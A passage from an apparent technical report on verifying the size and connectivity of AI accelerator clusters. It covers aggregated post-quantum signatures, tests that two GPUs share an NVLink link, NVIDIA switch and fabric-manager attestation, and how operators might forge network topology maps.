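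In other lattice schemes, signatures can be added together directly if all the devices sign in the same time period. *Lemur* (Lin, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined signature of 380 kilobytes for about a million signers. Checking a combined signature from 1,024 signers took 15 milliseconds, so at that rate checking one from 100,800 might take about 1.5 seconds.

| Signatures from 100,800 accelerators | Size | Resists quantum computers |
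|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384, separate | 9.7 MB | No |
| BLS, combined, with bitmap | 12.6 kB | No |
| SLH-DSA-128f, separate | 1.7 GB | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44, separate | 244 MB | Yes |
| Falcon-512, separate | 67 MB | Yes |
| Falcon-512, ten LaBRADOR proofs | 740 kB | Yes |
| Lemur, combined | Up to 380 kB | Yes |
| XMSS, one leanVM proof | About 210 kB | Yes |

The "yes" entries are less certain for the newer schemes. Lie and Marsh call Chipmunk, a predecessor of Lemur, arguably the strongest lattice multi-signature available. But Lin and colleagues estimate that Chipmunk's published settings give about 30 bits of security instead of the claimed 112, which would let an ordinary computer break it. A chip maker that built such a scheme into its hardware could not easily replace it.

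*QUASI* (Ioffe and Malkhi, November 2026) makes hash-based signatures smaller without succinct proofs. Each member of a group signs only a few symbols of an encoded statement, which makes each contribution more than ten times smaller. Together, the contributions confirm the whole statement if fewer than a third of the members are corrupt. The scheme assumes that the honest members have already agreed on one statement. Attestation can't assume this, because it has to find out which devices would sign something different.

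XMSS and Lemur also require the chip to record which time periods it has used, because signing two messages in the same period can let an attacker forge signatures on other messages. Lemur's benchmark uses a tree of height 20, enough for about a million periods, or 20 years of signing every ten minutes. The operator must never be able to reset that record during those 20 years.

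## Proving that two accelerators share a fast link

The signatures only establish which accelerators exist, no matter how the verifier combines them. To check that the 72 accelerators in a declared rack share scale-up links, the verifier also needs evidence of how the chips are connected. The two chips at the ends of a link can produce some of that evidence.

Suppose the operator declares that accelerators A and B are in the same rack, but B is in the next rack and only the scale-out network joins them. A and B could be tested for a fast link in four ways, from weakest to strongest: they could sign each other's identities, agree on a key over the link, answer a challenge within a time limit, or send a large block of data within a time limit.

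### Signing the identity at the far end

Cluster software already collects information about which accelerators are connected. The program TopKV, described in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026), starts by running NVIDIA's command-line tool and reading its table of NVLink connections. The tool runs on the host computer, so an operator can change its output. A verifier would need the accelerator itself to sign the identity of its neighbour. O'Gara and colleagues proposed a similar scheme, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks those of the chips it connects to. However, no accelerator on sale gives outsiders a signed list of its neighbours.

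In a GB200 rack, each accelerator's NVLink cables run to a switch, so accelerator A can get information about accelerator B only from messages that pass through the switch. If A copies an identifier out of a message, anything on the path could have put it there. If A sends a fresh challenge and B signs it, the signature proves that B took part, but not that the two share a fast link, because the operator can carry the challenge over Ethernet to B in the next rack and feed B's answer back into A's NVLink port.

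Researchers call this kind of relaying a cuckoo attack. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal to use two checks. Ordinary attestation shows that a genuine security module exists, and a separate test must show that the module is in the device being checked.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) shows how to prove that two protected programs are on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that only programs on that machine can derive. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the program there derives a different key and can't decrypt the nonce. Two accelerators have no common hardware secret from which to derive such a key. A manufacturer could install the same secret in all 72 accelerators of a rack, but accelerators would keep it after the operator moved them, so it wouldn't prove that two of them still share a fast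 link.

### Agreeing on a key over the link

A and B can also use the link to set up a shared key. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, A picks a secret number a and sends g^a, B picks a secret number b and sends g^b, and both can then calculate g^(ab), which an eavesdropper can't. Each accelerator signs g^a, g^b, both identities and the verifier's nonce, so the operator can't substitute its own values. A and B then use the shared key to encrypt everything they send each other through those ports.

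The operator can still forward the exchange between the racks, because messages can be relayed without being interpreted. To fake a signed identity, the operator only has to forward a few hundred bytes once. But if the firmware blocks use of the port without the agreed key, the operator also has to forward all later traffic between A and B, and the connection will be as slow as the network beneath it. The key agreement doesn't measure that slowness, so the verifier also needs a way to time the connection.

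### Answering within a time limit

Brands and Chaum introduced distance bounding in 1994 to stop relay attacks, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026). Payment cards and wireless car keys are typical targets of such attacks. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) gives the formula

d = c × (τ − t_p) / 2,

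where τ is the measured round-trip time, t_p is the time the other device takes to process the challenge, and c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. If the round trip takes 120 nanoseconds and processing takes 100, the other device is at most 3 metres away. To enforce a maximum distance d_max, the verifier rejects any answer that takes longer than 2 × d_max/c + t_max, where t_max is the longest processing time it allows.

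Signing takes far too long, and its duration varies too much, to be part of the timed exchange. The protocol therefore has three phases:

1. **Setup:** B picks a string of random bits and commits to it, for example by sending a hash of the bits and a random number.
2. **Rapid exchange:** A sends one random bit at a time. B combines each with the next bit of its own string and immediately returns the result. A times every answer.
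3. **Verification:** B reveals its string and signs the whole exchange. A checks the answers, then signs the longest time it measured.

An operator who wants B's answers to arrive early has to guess A's bits. The chance of guessing all of them is 1 in 2^n for n rounds, or about 1 in 4 billion for 32 rounds.

Neighbouring racks are roughly a metre apart, so moving B to the next rack adds only about 7 nanoseconds to the round trip, far less than a GPU takes to respond. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that a short write from one B200 to another took a median of 3.7 microseconds over plain NVLink and 14.5 microseconds with encryption. If honest answers vary by one microsecond and the verifier accepts the slowest of them, a chip that answers quickly could be 150 metres away and still pass. If B normally takes a microsecond to answer, overclocking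 it to run 5% faster adds another 7.5 metres.

The clock also adds some error. *Time, Computational Complexity, and Probability in the Analysis of Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2017) gives an example in which a processor measures 4 clock ticks for a signal that took 4.4. The missing 0.4 ticks correspond to 2.5 metres on a 24-megahertz processor but only 3 centimetres on a B200 running at about 2 gigahertz, so for a GPU the processing time is by far the larger problem.

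*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) says that distance-bounding protocols tolerate errors of only several nanoseconds and need special hardware that commodity devices lack. *simTPM* (2019), which puts a security chip on a phone's SIM card, considers distance bounding over the wired USB connection between the card and the phone's processor. The test would run while the phone starts, when nothing else uses the processor or the connection, but the paper still warns that a suitable threshold is generally difficult to calculate.

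Nobody appears to have built distance bounding between two accelerators. Alpay and Alpay, who made the latency maps of GPUs, measured the distance from a rented B200 to internet-connected computers at known locations. They used 169 measuring points and discarded one impossible result. The rest placed the GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They note that a dishonest host can add delay but can't remove it, so a short time is good evidence of closeness, but a long time is poor evidence of distance. The same is true between A and B, but a precision of 44 kilometres is too coarse to tell one rack from another.

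Even perfect timing would leave a gap. Two accelerators can be a metre apart with nothing but a slow cable between them.

### Sending a large block of data

A bandwidth challenge tests the link's speed directly. NVIDIA's figure of 1.8 terabytes per second for a GB200 GPU counts both directions, so NVLink can carry 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) one way. A 90 GB block then takes 0.1 seconds to send. A fast network card handles 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so the same block takes 0.9 seconds.

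The test could work like this:

1. The verifier sends A and B a nonce.
2. A creates a random secret key, mixes it with the nonce, and expands the result into 90 gigabytes of random-looking data, which it sends to B through the NVLink port.
3. B hashes the data as it arrives and signs the hash, the nonce and both identities.
4. A compares B's hash with its own, then signs the result and the time it took.
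5. The verifier checks both signatures and the time.

The data has to depend on A's secret key as well as the nonce. Otherwise, a computer next to B could generate all 90 gigabytes, and nothing would have to cross the link. The operator could also generate the data next to B after learning A's key during the test, because sending a key takes only a few dozen bytes. The test therefore has to run in the accelerator's firmware, or in a protected program whose code the verifier has checked. An ordinary program would expose the key, because the host can read its memory.

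A genuine link will be slower than its rated speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 510 GB/s between two B300 GPUs inside a protected virtual machine.

| Path | Speed | Time for 90 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, rated speed | 900 GB/s | 0.10 s |
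| NVLink, 18% slower because of encryption | 738 GB/s | 0.12 s |
| NVLink between two B300s, as measured | 510 GB/s | 0.18 s |
| One 800 Gbit/s network card | 100 GB/s | 0.90 s |
| One 400 Gbit/s port, as in the example cluster | 50 GB/s | 1.80 s |
| PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a server | 31.5 GB/s | 2.86 s |

All the NVLink times fall within a deadline of 0.3 seconds, and the others exceed it. The gap is wide enough that the verifier doesn't have to trust a clock in the operator's building. If a round trip between the verifier and the cluster takes 50 milliseconds, an honest pair at the measured B300 speed still answers in about 0.23 seconds. The delay matters less with a larger block, which doesn't have to fit in memory because B can discard data after hashing it.

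The deadline has to suit the hardware. The older H100's NVLink is also rated at 900 GB/s, but that figure is the total for both directions. It can send only 450 GB/s one way, so an honest pair needs at least 0.2 seconds.

#### Noise and contention

Other traffic slows the test. If a training job uses half the bandwidth between two B300s, the transfer takes 0.35 seconds and the pair fails even though it shares a fast link. The operator should pause the job, and the verifier should allow several attempts and use the fastest time rather than the average, because interference can only make a link look slower than it is.

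Pausing for the test takes little time. A rack of 72 accelerators has 2,556 pairs, and 36 pairs can run the test at once, in both directions, with each accelerator in only one pair. Testing every pair therefore takes 71 rounds of 0.3 seconds each, or about 21 seconds. All 1,400 racks can run the test simultaneously.

NVIDIA and AMD already provide bandwidth tests that help operators find faulty equipment. NVIDIA's *Run NCCL Benchmarks* describes software that compares measured speeds with a threshold for each type of GPU. AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes tests of the links inside a server and of each network connection. Measuring bandwidth is therefore practical, but the operator runs these tests and could edit the results.

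NVIDIA's *Validation Results* also shows that the speedup from NVLink depends on the traffic pattern. On four GB200 servers at Amazon, a test in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU reached 607 GB/s with NVLink between the servers and 62 GB/s without it, a ratio of almost 10. In a test that adds up numbers from all the GPUs, the speeds were 471 and 102 GB/s, a ratio of less than 5, probably because much of that traffic can stay inside each server. Testing separate pairs of GPUs gives the clearest result.

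One pair of runs is a good reason to measure speed instead of trusting settings. On two GB200 servers at Google, NVIDIA lists 781.51 GB/s with NVLink between servers "enabled" and 781.54 GB/s with it "disabled", so the setting presumably had no effect.

#### Bundled network cards

The operator can imitate a fast link by using several slow ones together. Moving S bytes within D seconds proves a bandwidth of at least S/D, so moving 90 gigabytes in 0.3 seconds proves at least 300 GB/s. Four 800 Gbit/s cards, or eight of the example cluster's 400 Gbit/s ports, together carry 400 GB/s and finish the same transfer in 0.225 seconds.

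The example operator doesn't have to buy extra cards. A can pass most of the data over NVLink to seven neighbours in its rack, which send it out through their network ports. Seven neighbours of B receive it and pass it to B over NVLink. If the verifier tests one pair at a time, every other port in the rack is available to carry this traffic.

Testing 36 pairs at once limits this trick but doesn't prevent it, because only the pairs with a misplaced accelerator need the network. Each of those pairs uses eight ports, and a rack has 72, so the operator could hide up to nine misplaced accelerators per rack. In response, the verifier can order every accelerator to fill its network port with similar test data during the NVLink test, so that no declared port is free to carry traffic for those pairs.

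If the operator installs eight additional ports for every accelerator, it passes the test because it has 400 GB/s between the racks. That would satisfy a rule about bandwidth, but not a rule about whether two accelerators share an NVLink switch, because the test measures speed and can't identify the equipment that provides it.

#### Bandwidth tests against cheats

Researchers have built bandwidth tests that allow for dishonest participants, but for much slower connections. *Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure the internet connection of a wireless access point whose owner earns money for providing bandwidth. Several servers simultaneously send the access point digital signatures, which nobody else can produce in advance. The access point answers with a short hash, and the verifier uses the median of the times that the servers report. With honest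 servers, the method measured connections of up to 1,000 megabits per second with an error of at most 8% in 100-millisecond tests.

Sheng and colleagues also tested an attack they call rushing, in which corrupt servers secretly send their data to the access point by another route. With two corrupt servers out of ten, a 250 Mbit/s connection appeared to have 331 Mbit/s. To correct for this, they multiply the result by (1 − 2β)/(1 − β), where β is the share of corrupt servers. Here β is 0.2, so the factor is 0.75 and the guaranteed bandwidth drops to 249 Mbit/s. An operator with extracted keys could similarly rush data between accelerators by generating it next to the receiver.

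*FlashFlow* (2020) presents a similar test of relay capacity for Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is communicating with whom. A malicious relay can exaggerate its capacity by at most 33%. If a test for accelerators had the same weakness, a 100 GB/s card could pass for a 133 GB/s one, still far below NVLink. However, NVLink is 7,200 times as fast as the fastest connections in these experiments. There also seems to be no published version for accelerators that withstands a dishonest operator.

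### What a device in the middle can imitate

The table shows how the tests would turn out for A and B, depending on where B really is. The time limit allows for one microsecond of variation, and the bandwidth test uses 90 gigabytes and 0.3 seconds.

| Where B really is | Signed identity | Key agreement | Time limit | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A's rack, as declared | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
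| Next rack, one network port | Pass | Pass | May pass | Fail |
| Next rack, eight pooled ports | Pass | Pass | May pass | Pass, unless the ports are busy |
| 1,100 km away, one network port | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In A's rack, with unlisted chips on the same switches | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A relay can copy an identifier and forward a signature or a key exchange, but it can't make a signal arrive sooner or carry more data than its own connections allow. A relay that is fast enough passes every test, and in a GB200 rack the NVLink switch is always such a relay between the accelerators.

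### What existing standards offer

Accelerators already contain much of the cryptography needed for key agreement. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard that lets one component authenticate another and set up an encrypted session with it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie–Hellman exchange between the driver on the host processor and the firmware in the GPU. The resulting session authenticates the GPU to a host, but a link test needs two GPUs to authenticate each other.

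Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. The SPDM protocol provides the authentication, and the TDISP protocol controls when a device may join a protected virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any PCIe switch on the path must let the encrypted traffic flow through. Successful encryption therefore doesn't prove that two devices share a direct cable. Gu and colleagues report that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in February 2026, and that NVIDIA's driver was still using the older method of copying encrypted data through shared memory.

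NVLink encryption comes closest to what a verifier needs. The H100 generation doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs, but Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for it. In NVIDIA's forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer confirmed that the encryption works on servers with eight B200s. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that one protected virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs, far fewer than the 72 in a GB200 rack. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, Nertney and Gilson announced a design that spans several servers.

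Encryption convinces the two endpoints but nobody else. Both GPUs hold the same key, so either could have produced any message encrypted with it, and a recording of the traffic would prove nothing to a regulator. For a third-party proof, both accelerators would have to sign a record containing:

- the verifier's nonce;
- both device identities and the ports they used;
- a hash of the messages in the key exchange;
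- the amount of data sent and the time it took.

NVIDIA's published attestation results have no fields for such a record. Each accelerator could sign one list of its 71 neighbours, so adding the fields wouldn't require millions of signatures. At 100 bytes per neighbour, the lists for the whole example cluster would total about 716 megabytes. As with BLS keys, though, only the manufacturer could add this feature to the firmware.

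### Undeclared links

All these tests can show that a link exists. None of them can show that an undeclared link doesn't exist.

If A and B pass the bandwidth test, they had a fast connection at that moment, although the operator can unplug it afterwards. If they fail, they may have no fast connection, or the operator may have hidden one by unplugging a cable, slowing a port or discarding some of the data. Under a cap on cluster size, an operator gains by failing and can easily make a working link look slow for 21 seconds.

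Even if the verifier asked all 5.08 billion pairs in the example cluster to try to reach each other, it couldn't distinguish an operator that had disconnected its secret links during the test from one that never had any. Data can also take a path that the test doesn't use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that GPUs could exchange data through PCIe and the host processor instead of their direct links, though more slowly, or that a few compromised devices could carry training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

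Unlisted accelerators are even harder to find this way, since the verifier doesn't know which chips to query. But if the operator plugs them into the NVLink switches of a declared rack, each extra chip occupies a port on those switches.

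## Using switches and fabric managers as witnesses

A witness is a device whose signed report about its neighbours supports a claim about a link. An NVLink switch could report that a port is in use even if the chip plugged into it is unlisted and doesn't respond to the verifier. The link tests described so far used only accelerators as witnesses, and they couldn't distinguish NVLink from eight network ports working together. A signed list of the accelerators on each switch could distinguish the two.

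A fuller map exists in the fabric manager, the software that discovers and configures a cluster's switches and links, but the operator runs it.

### Eight GPUs and four switches

NVIDIA already offers a small version of a switch check in a mode called Protected PCIe (PPCIe). It applies to servers with eight Hopper-generation GPUs, such as the H100, and four NVSwitches, the chips that carry NVLink traffic between the GPUs.

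PPCIe mode exists for speed. As NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains, the company's usual security model treats NVLink and the switches as untrusted, so a GPU has to encrypt data before sending it to another GPU, which slows some workloads. PPCIe sends this data unencrypted, so the customer has to trust the switches and needs to check them as well as the GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* documents the check in 16 steps, which come down to these:

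1. The user starts the tool and chooses whether to verify the evidence locally or through NVIDIA's remote service.
2. The tool counts the GPUs and the switches.
3. It confirms that each of them is configured for protected operation.
4. It collects a signed report from every GPU, or loads the reports from a file, and verifies them.
5. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
6. If the switches pass, it runs a topology check to confirm that the devices are connected in the expected way.
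7. It marks the GPUs as ready for work and prints the results.

In the sample run from NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool finds eight GPUs and four switches. It generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. The run ends with a table showing that all five stages succeeded, including the last, "Topology checks".

### Comparing the two lists

Three fields in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's attestation results provide the evidence about links. A GPU's results can list its interfaces to the switches. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's results can contain its own interface identifier and a list of its interfaces to the GPUs. In a complete server, each GPU lists all four switches and each switch lists all eight GPUs, so both ends report all 32 GPU–switch pairs.

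NVIDIA's description of the topology check doesn't explain how the tool compares these lists. If the entries are the identifiers of the devices at the far end, a verifier could apply two rules:

- Every GPU must list the identifiers of the same four switches, and those switches must have sent reports.
- Every switch must list the same eight GPUs.

Suppose the operator submits reports from seven GPUs in server X and one in server Y, together with reports from X's four switches. The GPU in Y lists Y's switches, so only 28 of the 32 GPU-switch pairs match. X's switches also list X's eighth GPU, which sent no report. Checking each device's report separately would not have exposed this substitution.

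This comparison lets a verifier count the GPUs that a switch lists, but not match each one to a particular GPU report, because the GPU results that NVIDIA documents have no field for the GPU's own interface identifier. An operator that had extracted a GPU's key could sell that GPU, replace it with an unregistered one and forge the old GPU's report. The switches would still list eight GPUs. If the results included the identifier, the verifier could record it at enrolment and notice the change.

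NVIDIA also marks all three fields as optional, and version 2.0 of the results doesn't contain them. A verifier should therefore treat a missing list as a failure. The field descriptions don't specify when a device reads its list. If it reads it only at start-up, a fresh nonce doesn't prove that the connections are still the same.

The tool checks for a topology that NVIDIA fixed in advance. NVIDIA's August release notes (2025) limit PPCIe to air-cooled servers in which all eight GPUs and all four switches belong to one virtual machine. A verifier couldn't use the tool as it stands to find out how a rack of 72 accelerators is connected.

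Lists of GPU–switch pairs would also miss links between switches. NVIDIA's DGX-2, an older server, has two boards, each with eight GPUs and six NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA, the only NVLink connections between the boards run from switch to switch. The lists would therefore make the DGX-2 look like two separate groups of eight GPUs, although all 16 can exchange data over NVLink. To detect such a connection, a verifier would need each switch to list neighbouring switches too.

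### Running the check for an outsider

The table of results is ordinary text on the customer's machine, so an operator who is also the customer can make it show any result. The operator can also use a server that fails the check, because according to NVIDIA's release notes, users can set the "ready" flag by hand in full confidential-computing mode. An outside verifier therefore needs the signed device reports and has to compare the lists on a computer it controls.

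Version 2 of the tool makes this easier. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* includes options for loading GPU and switch reports from files, choosing the nonce, and applying a custom policy file. The verifier could send a nonce, receive the two files, and apply a policy that rejects missing fields. The guide still lists the eight-GPU server as a prerequisite, so the verifier might have to adapt the tool to run it elsewhere.

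Another company's attestation service may not evaluate the evidence independently. Intel describes a GPU attestation service that sends the evidence to NVIDIA, checks the certificate on the reply, and copies NVIDIA's results into its own token.

### Support for several GPUs

NVIDIA hardware now supports multi-GPU attestation, so papers that describe it as unavailable are out of date. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes listed support for eight Hopper GPUs through PPCIe but still limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine, as in NVIDIA's first protected mode. A white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur from the same month covers a multi-GPU mode for Blackwell.

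Cloud companies' software can now accept this evidence. Google Cloud documents a PPCIe format that accepts a list of GPU reports and a list of switch reports, and a "Multi-GPU Secure Passthrough" format for which it describes a list of GPU reports.

Newer protected modes, in which GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, may help a regulator less than they help a customer. The customer no longer has to trust the switches with its data, so there is less commercial reason to attest the switches. But a cluster's verifier still needs evidence from the switches to find out what is connected to what.

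### The switches in a GB200 rack

Each of the nine switch trays in a GB200 rack produces several signed reports. NVIDIA lists the following parts:

| Part of the tray | What the signed report covers |
|---|---|
| Management controller, a small computer that looks after the tray | Its firmware |
| FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | Its configuration |
| Main processor | The firmware that starts it |
| Each of the two NVSwitch chips | The switch firmware |
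| TPM, a security chip for the main processor | The operating system's bootloaders and the firmware settings |

Separate security chips sign for the other parts, each with a key that never leaves the chip. Including the TPM's report, each tray produces six signed reports, so the 12,600 trays in the example cluster produce 75,600. If each report takes one millisecond to check, 64 processor cores can check them all in 1.2 seconds.

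An outside verifier can use the management controller to obtain all of these reports except the TPM's, but the operator would have to provide a login. The controller can withhold a signed report but can't alter it unnoticed. NVIDIA's switch software has a command for requesting reports that makes the nonce optional, and the controller generates one if the caller doesn't. A verifier should always send its own nonce, because otherwise an operator could present an old report with a nonce the controller generated.

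The TPM's report is harder to appraise. The measurements NVIDIA lists include the BIOS, the bootloaders and the platform configuration, but of these only the BIOS measurement has a published reference value. A verifier would have to approve the others another way, for example by recording them at enrolment and investigating later changes.

None of the documented measurements covers the state of a link or the identity of a neighbour. A tray with approved firmware would pass whether it had 72 accelerators attached, 71, or none. The firmware check would still be needed to trust any future list of neighbours, since altered switch firmware could produce a false one.

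### What a rack-level list could add

The information for such a list already exists inside the rack. NVIDIA shows a GPU with 18 NVLinks to the nine switch trays, and NVIDIA (2025) shows 18 NVLink switches in the rack, so presumably each GPU has one link to each switch. There would then be 72 × 18 = 1,296 GPU-switch pairs per rack, and about 1.8 million in the example cluster. If each GPU and switch signed a list of its neighbours' 8-byte identifiers, the lists would total about 29 megabytes for the whole cluster.

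NVIDIA's instructions require every link to be up at full speed, so a healthy rack should match its declaration exactly. If one tray is down, every GPU loses two links and 144 of the 1,296 pairs disappear. A verifier could easily recognise this pattern.

Lists would also close the loophole that pooled network ports left in the bandwidth test, because the NVLink switches in the declared rack would not list an accelerator in the next rack. The bandwidth test is still useful because, according to NVIDIA's *Topology and NVLink*, a port's status shows whether it is up, down or disabled at one moment but doesn't confirm that the path works under load.

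The *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* describes records from NVIDIA's rack controller that give the chassis, slot and host number of each node, and the location of each GPU. The records can also include a chassis serial number, taken from one of the cable cartridges at the back of the rack. If an operator moved a server to another rack, an accurate record would show a different chassis serial number.

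A verifier could compare these records with the slots in the device register, but a serial number by itself is easy to copy, and the operator controls the software that supplies the records. They would be good evidence of position only if the GPU or the switch read the serial number directly and included it in a signed report.

### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA says is in full production, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the processors, including all NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises rack-scale protection at nearly unencrypted speed, along with device attestation.

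Attesting a rack takes more than attesting each device in it. The GPUs and CPUs alone could produce 108 valid reports even if they were split between two half-filled racks. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson described the challenge as attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. The abstract of their talk lists the difficulty of binding separate components together, inconsistent implementations across the industry, and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

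Binding matters most for the link claim. It would tie the components' identities to the connections between them, so that an operator couldn't relay a request to a GPU elsewhere or swap in another genuine component. The abstract doesn't describe a solution.

Nertney and Gilson also mention out-of-band attestation, which normally means collecting reports through a separate management channel instead of through the main processor and its driver. A regulator then wouldn't have to run software inside the operator's virtual machines, but the reports would still travel over the operator's management network.

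### The network between racks

NVLink switches can witness only connections inside a rack. The example cluster's racks communicate over InfiniBand, which has a central program called a subnet manager. The subnet manager sends queries outward from one port, link by link. Each device it reaches returns a permanent identifier, its type and its number of ports, and the manager also reads the state and speed of each link. It then assigns an address to every port and configures where each switch forwards traffic.

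An InfiniBand network can't carry ordinary traffic until a subnet manager has configured it, so the manager's working map has to include every switch the network uses. This makes the map much better evidence than a manually entered inventory, but only if the verifier gets the real map. The operator can delete entries from a copy, or divide the machines into two InfiniBand networks, each with its own subnet manager, and hand over only one map. The map also doesn't include Ethernet connections between the same servers.

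NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) combines a subnet manager with network monitoring tools. One tool checks cables against a topology file, which NVIDIA says the user must provide before the check can start. If the operator writes the file, a pass proves only that the cables match the operator's plan. A verifier could instead generate the file from the device register, but it would still need a way to trust the measurements.

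Ethernet has no equivalent of the subnet manager that every InfiniBand network must use. Each switch learns which addresses it can reach through which port. Many switches and network cards also use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol to announce their name and port number to the device at the other end of the cable. An operator's management software can collect these announcements and build a map of the network from them.

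Some of this information is becoming easier to obtain in a standard form. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* sets requirements for an interface that shows how a cluster's compute nodes and switches are connected, including over NVLink, so that schedulers can place jobs on nearby machines. The interface could also give a verifier a preliminary map of the topology. An operator that gave everyone a false map would slow down its own jobs, but it could give its scheduler an accurate map and the verifier a false one.

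Network switches can sign some evidence too. NVIDIA's manual for InfiniBand switches has a section on attestation with a TPM. If the switches' attestation reports cover the same kind of boot software as the TPM in a GB200 tray does, they would help show that a switch started with approved software, but not which cables were plugged into it.

### When the map changes during a run

An optical circuit switch makes the topology harder to determine, because software can change which fibres it connects in a fraction of a second. The switch uses movable mirrors or similar parts to send light from one fibre into another, without reading the data. Google uses such switches to connect racks of its TPU accelerators.

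Suppose the example cluster's four buildings are connected to each other only through an optical circuit switch, to which each building has one 400-gigabit link. The operator wants all four to train one model, and each building has computed its own change to the model (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*).

| Step | Connected buildings | What each building holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | (a + b)/2 in buildings 1 and 2; (c + d)/2 in buildings 3 and 4 |
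| 2 | 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | (a + b + c + d)/4 in all four |

At every moment, the map shows two clusters of 50,400 accelerators, but after two steps all four buildings have the average that a single cluster of 100,800 would have produced. Nobody has touched a cable, so an inspector's before-and-after photographs of the fibres would look the same.

The simplest answer is to count every connection the optical switch could make, which makes the four buildings one cluster. This follows the same principle as counting unused fibre. A rule that counts only the connections in use would need a record of all the switch's settings over the reporting period, which the operator's control software normally keeps.

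An optical circuit switch also can't identify the machines it connects, because it doesn't read the data passing through it. It can report that port 5 is connected to port 9, but not what is at the far end of either fibre. The packet switches in the buildings would have to supply those identities.

### Switches or endpoints

No device can report on the whole cluster, and the operator can interfere with each of them differently:

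| Witness | What it can report | How an operator can mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Its own NVLinks | Leave the accelerator off the register, so that nobody asks it |
| NVLink switch | Every accelerator attached to it | Unplug links before the check |
| Rack controller | The position of every GPU in the rack | Edit the records |
| InfiniBand subnet manager or UFM | Every device and link in one InfiniBand network | Edit the map, or omit a second network |
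| Ethernet switch | The names its neighbours announce | Change the names |
| Optical circuit switch | Which of its fibres it joins | Change the pairing between checks |

For scale-up links, reports from both ends are much stronger evidence than reports from one. Suppose NVIDIA added signed neighbour lists to GB200 racks, and the operator had sold an accelerator but kept a copy of its key. If the verifier relied on the accelerator's list alone, the operator could use the copied key to fake the accelerator's presence in the rack. If all 18 switches also had to list the accelerator, the operator would need their keys as well.

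Switches are particularly useful for catching an operator that hides accelerators to make its cluster look smaller. A hidden accelerator sends no report, but any uncompromised switch it is attached to would list it. The operator could avoid this by attaching the accelerator only to switches whose keys it had stolen, but that would limit the accelerator's bandwidth. With one stolen key, it would get a single NVLink carrying 50 gigabytes per second, no more than its ordinary network port. Getting half the normal NVLink bandwidth would require nine stolen switch keys.

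NVIDIA makes both ends, so they are not fully independent, and a state that distrusts NVIDIA gains little from the second signature. The 25,200 NVLink switches in the example cluster may also all run the same firmware, in which case one flaw could let an operator falsify all their lists.

Between racks, the verifier has less choice of witness. The endpoint there is a network card rather than an accelerator, so the verifier also has to establish which accelerator uses which card. Most links don't touch an endpoint. If each building in the example has a three-level network with full capacity at every level, the site has about 302,400 links, excluding those between buildings. Of these, 100,800 have a network card at one end and 201,600 run from switch to switch. For those between switches, the verifier has to rely on the switches' answers to discovery messages, which an operator may be able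 to forge.

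## Detecting forged links in a network map

Forged discovery messages are a familiar problem in software-defined networking (SDN), where a central program called the controller decides how every switch forwards traffic. Like InfiniBand's subnet manager, the controller needs a map of the links between switches. An attacker who adds a false link to the map can divert other people's traffic through a machine the attacker controls. Researchers have published attacks on these maps, and defences against them, since 2015.

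SDN controllers usually use LLDP to find links, the same protocol many Ethernet switches use to announce themselves. NVIDIA's *Port LLDP Info* describes a tool that discovers the topology by collecting LLDP data from switch ports, so LLDP's weaknesses matter for GPU clusters too.

### How a controller finds a link

Suppose a cable joins port 2 of switch A to port 1 of switch B.

1. The controller writes an LLDP packet that names switch A and port 2, and tells A to send it out of port 2.
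2. The packet crosses the cable and arrives at port 1 of B.
3. B has no forwarding rule for the packet, so it hands the packet to the controller and adds that it came in through port 1.
4. The controller records a link from A's port 2 to B's port 1.

Another packet, sent the other way, establishes the link from B to A. The open-source controller Floodlight repeats this every 15 seconds and drops a link after 35 seconds without a packet.

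The controller reads the start of the link from the packet and takes the end to be the switch that sent the packet back, but either can be wrong. If a server attached to switch B forges a packet that names switch F, the controller records a link from F to B. If an attacker relays a genuine packet from switch A to switch C, the controller records a link from A to C. Checking the packet's contents doesn't reveal the false link in the second case, because the contents are genuine.

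### Authentication codes and port labels

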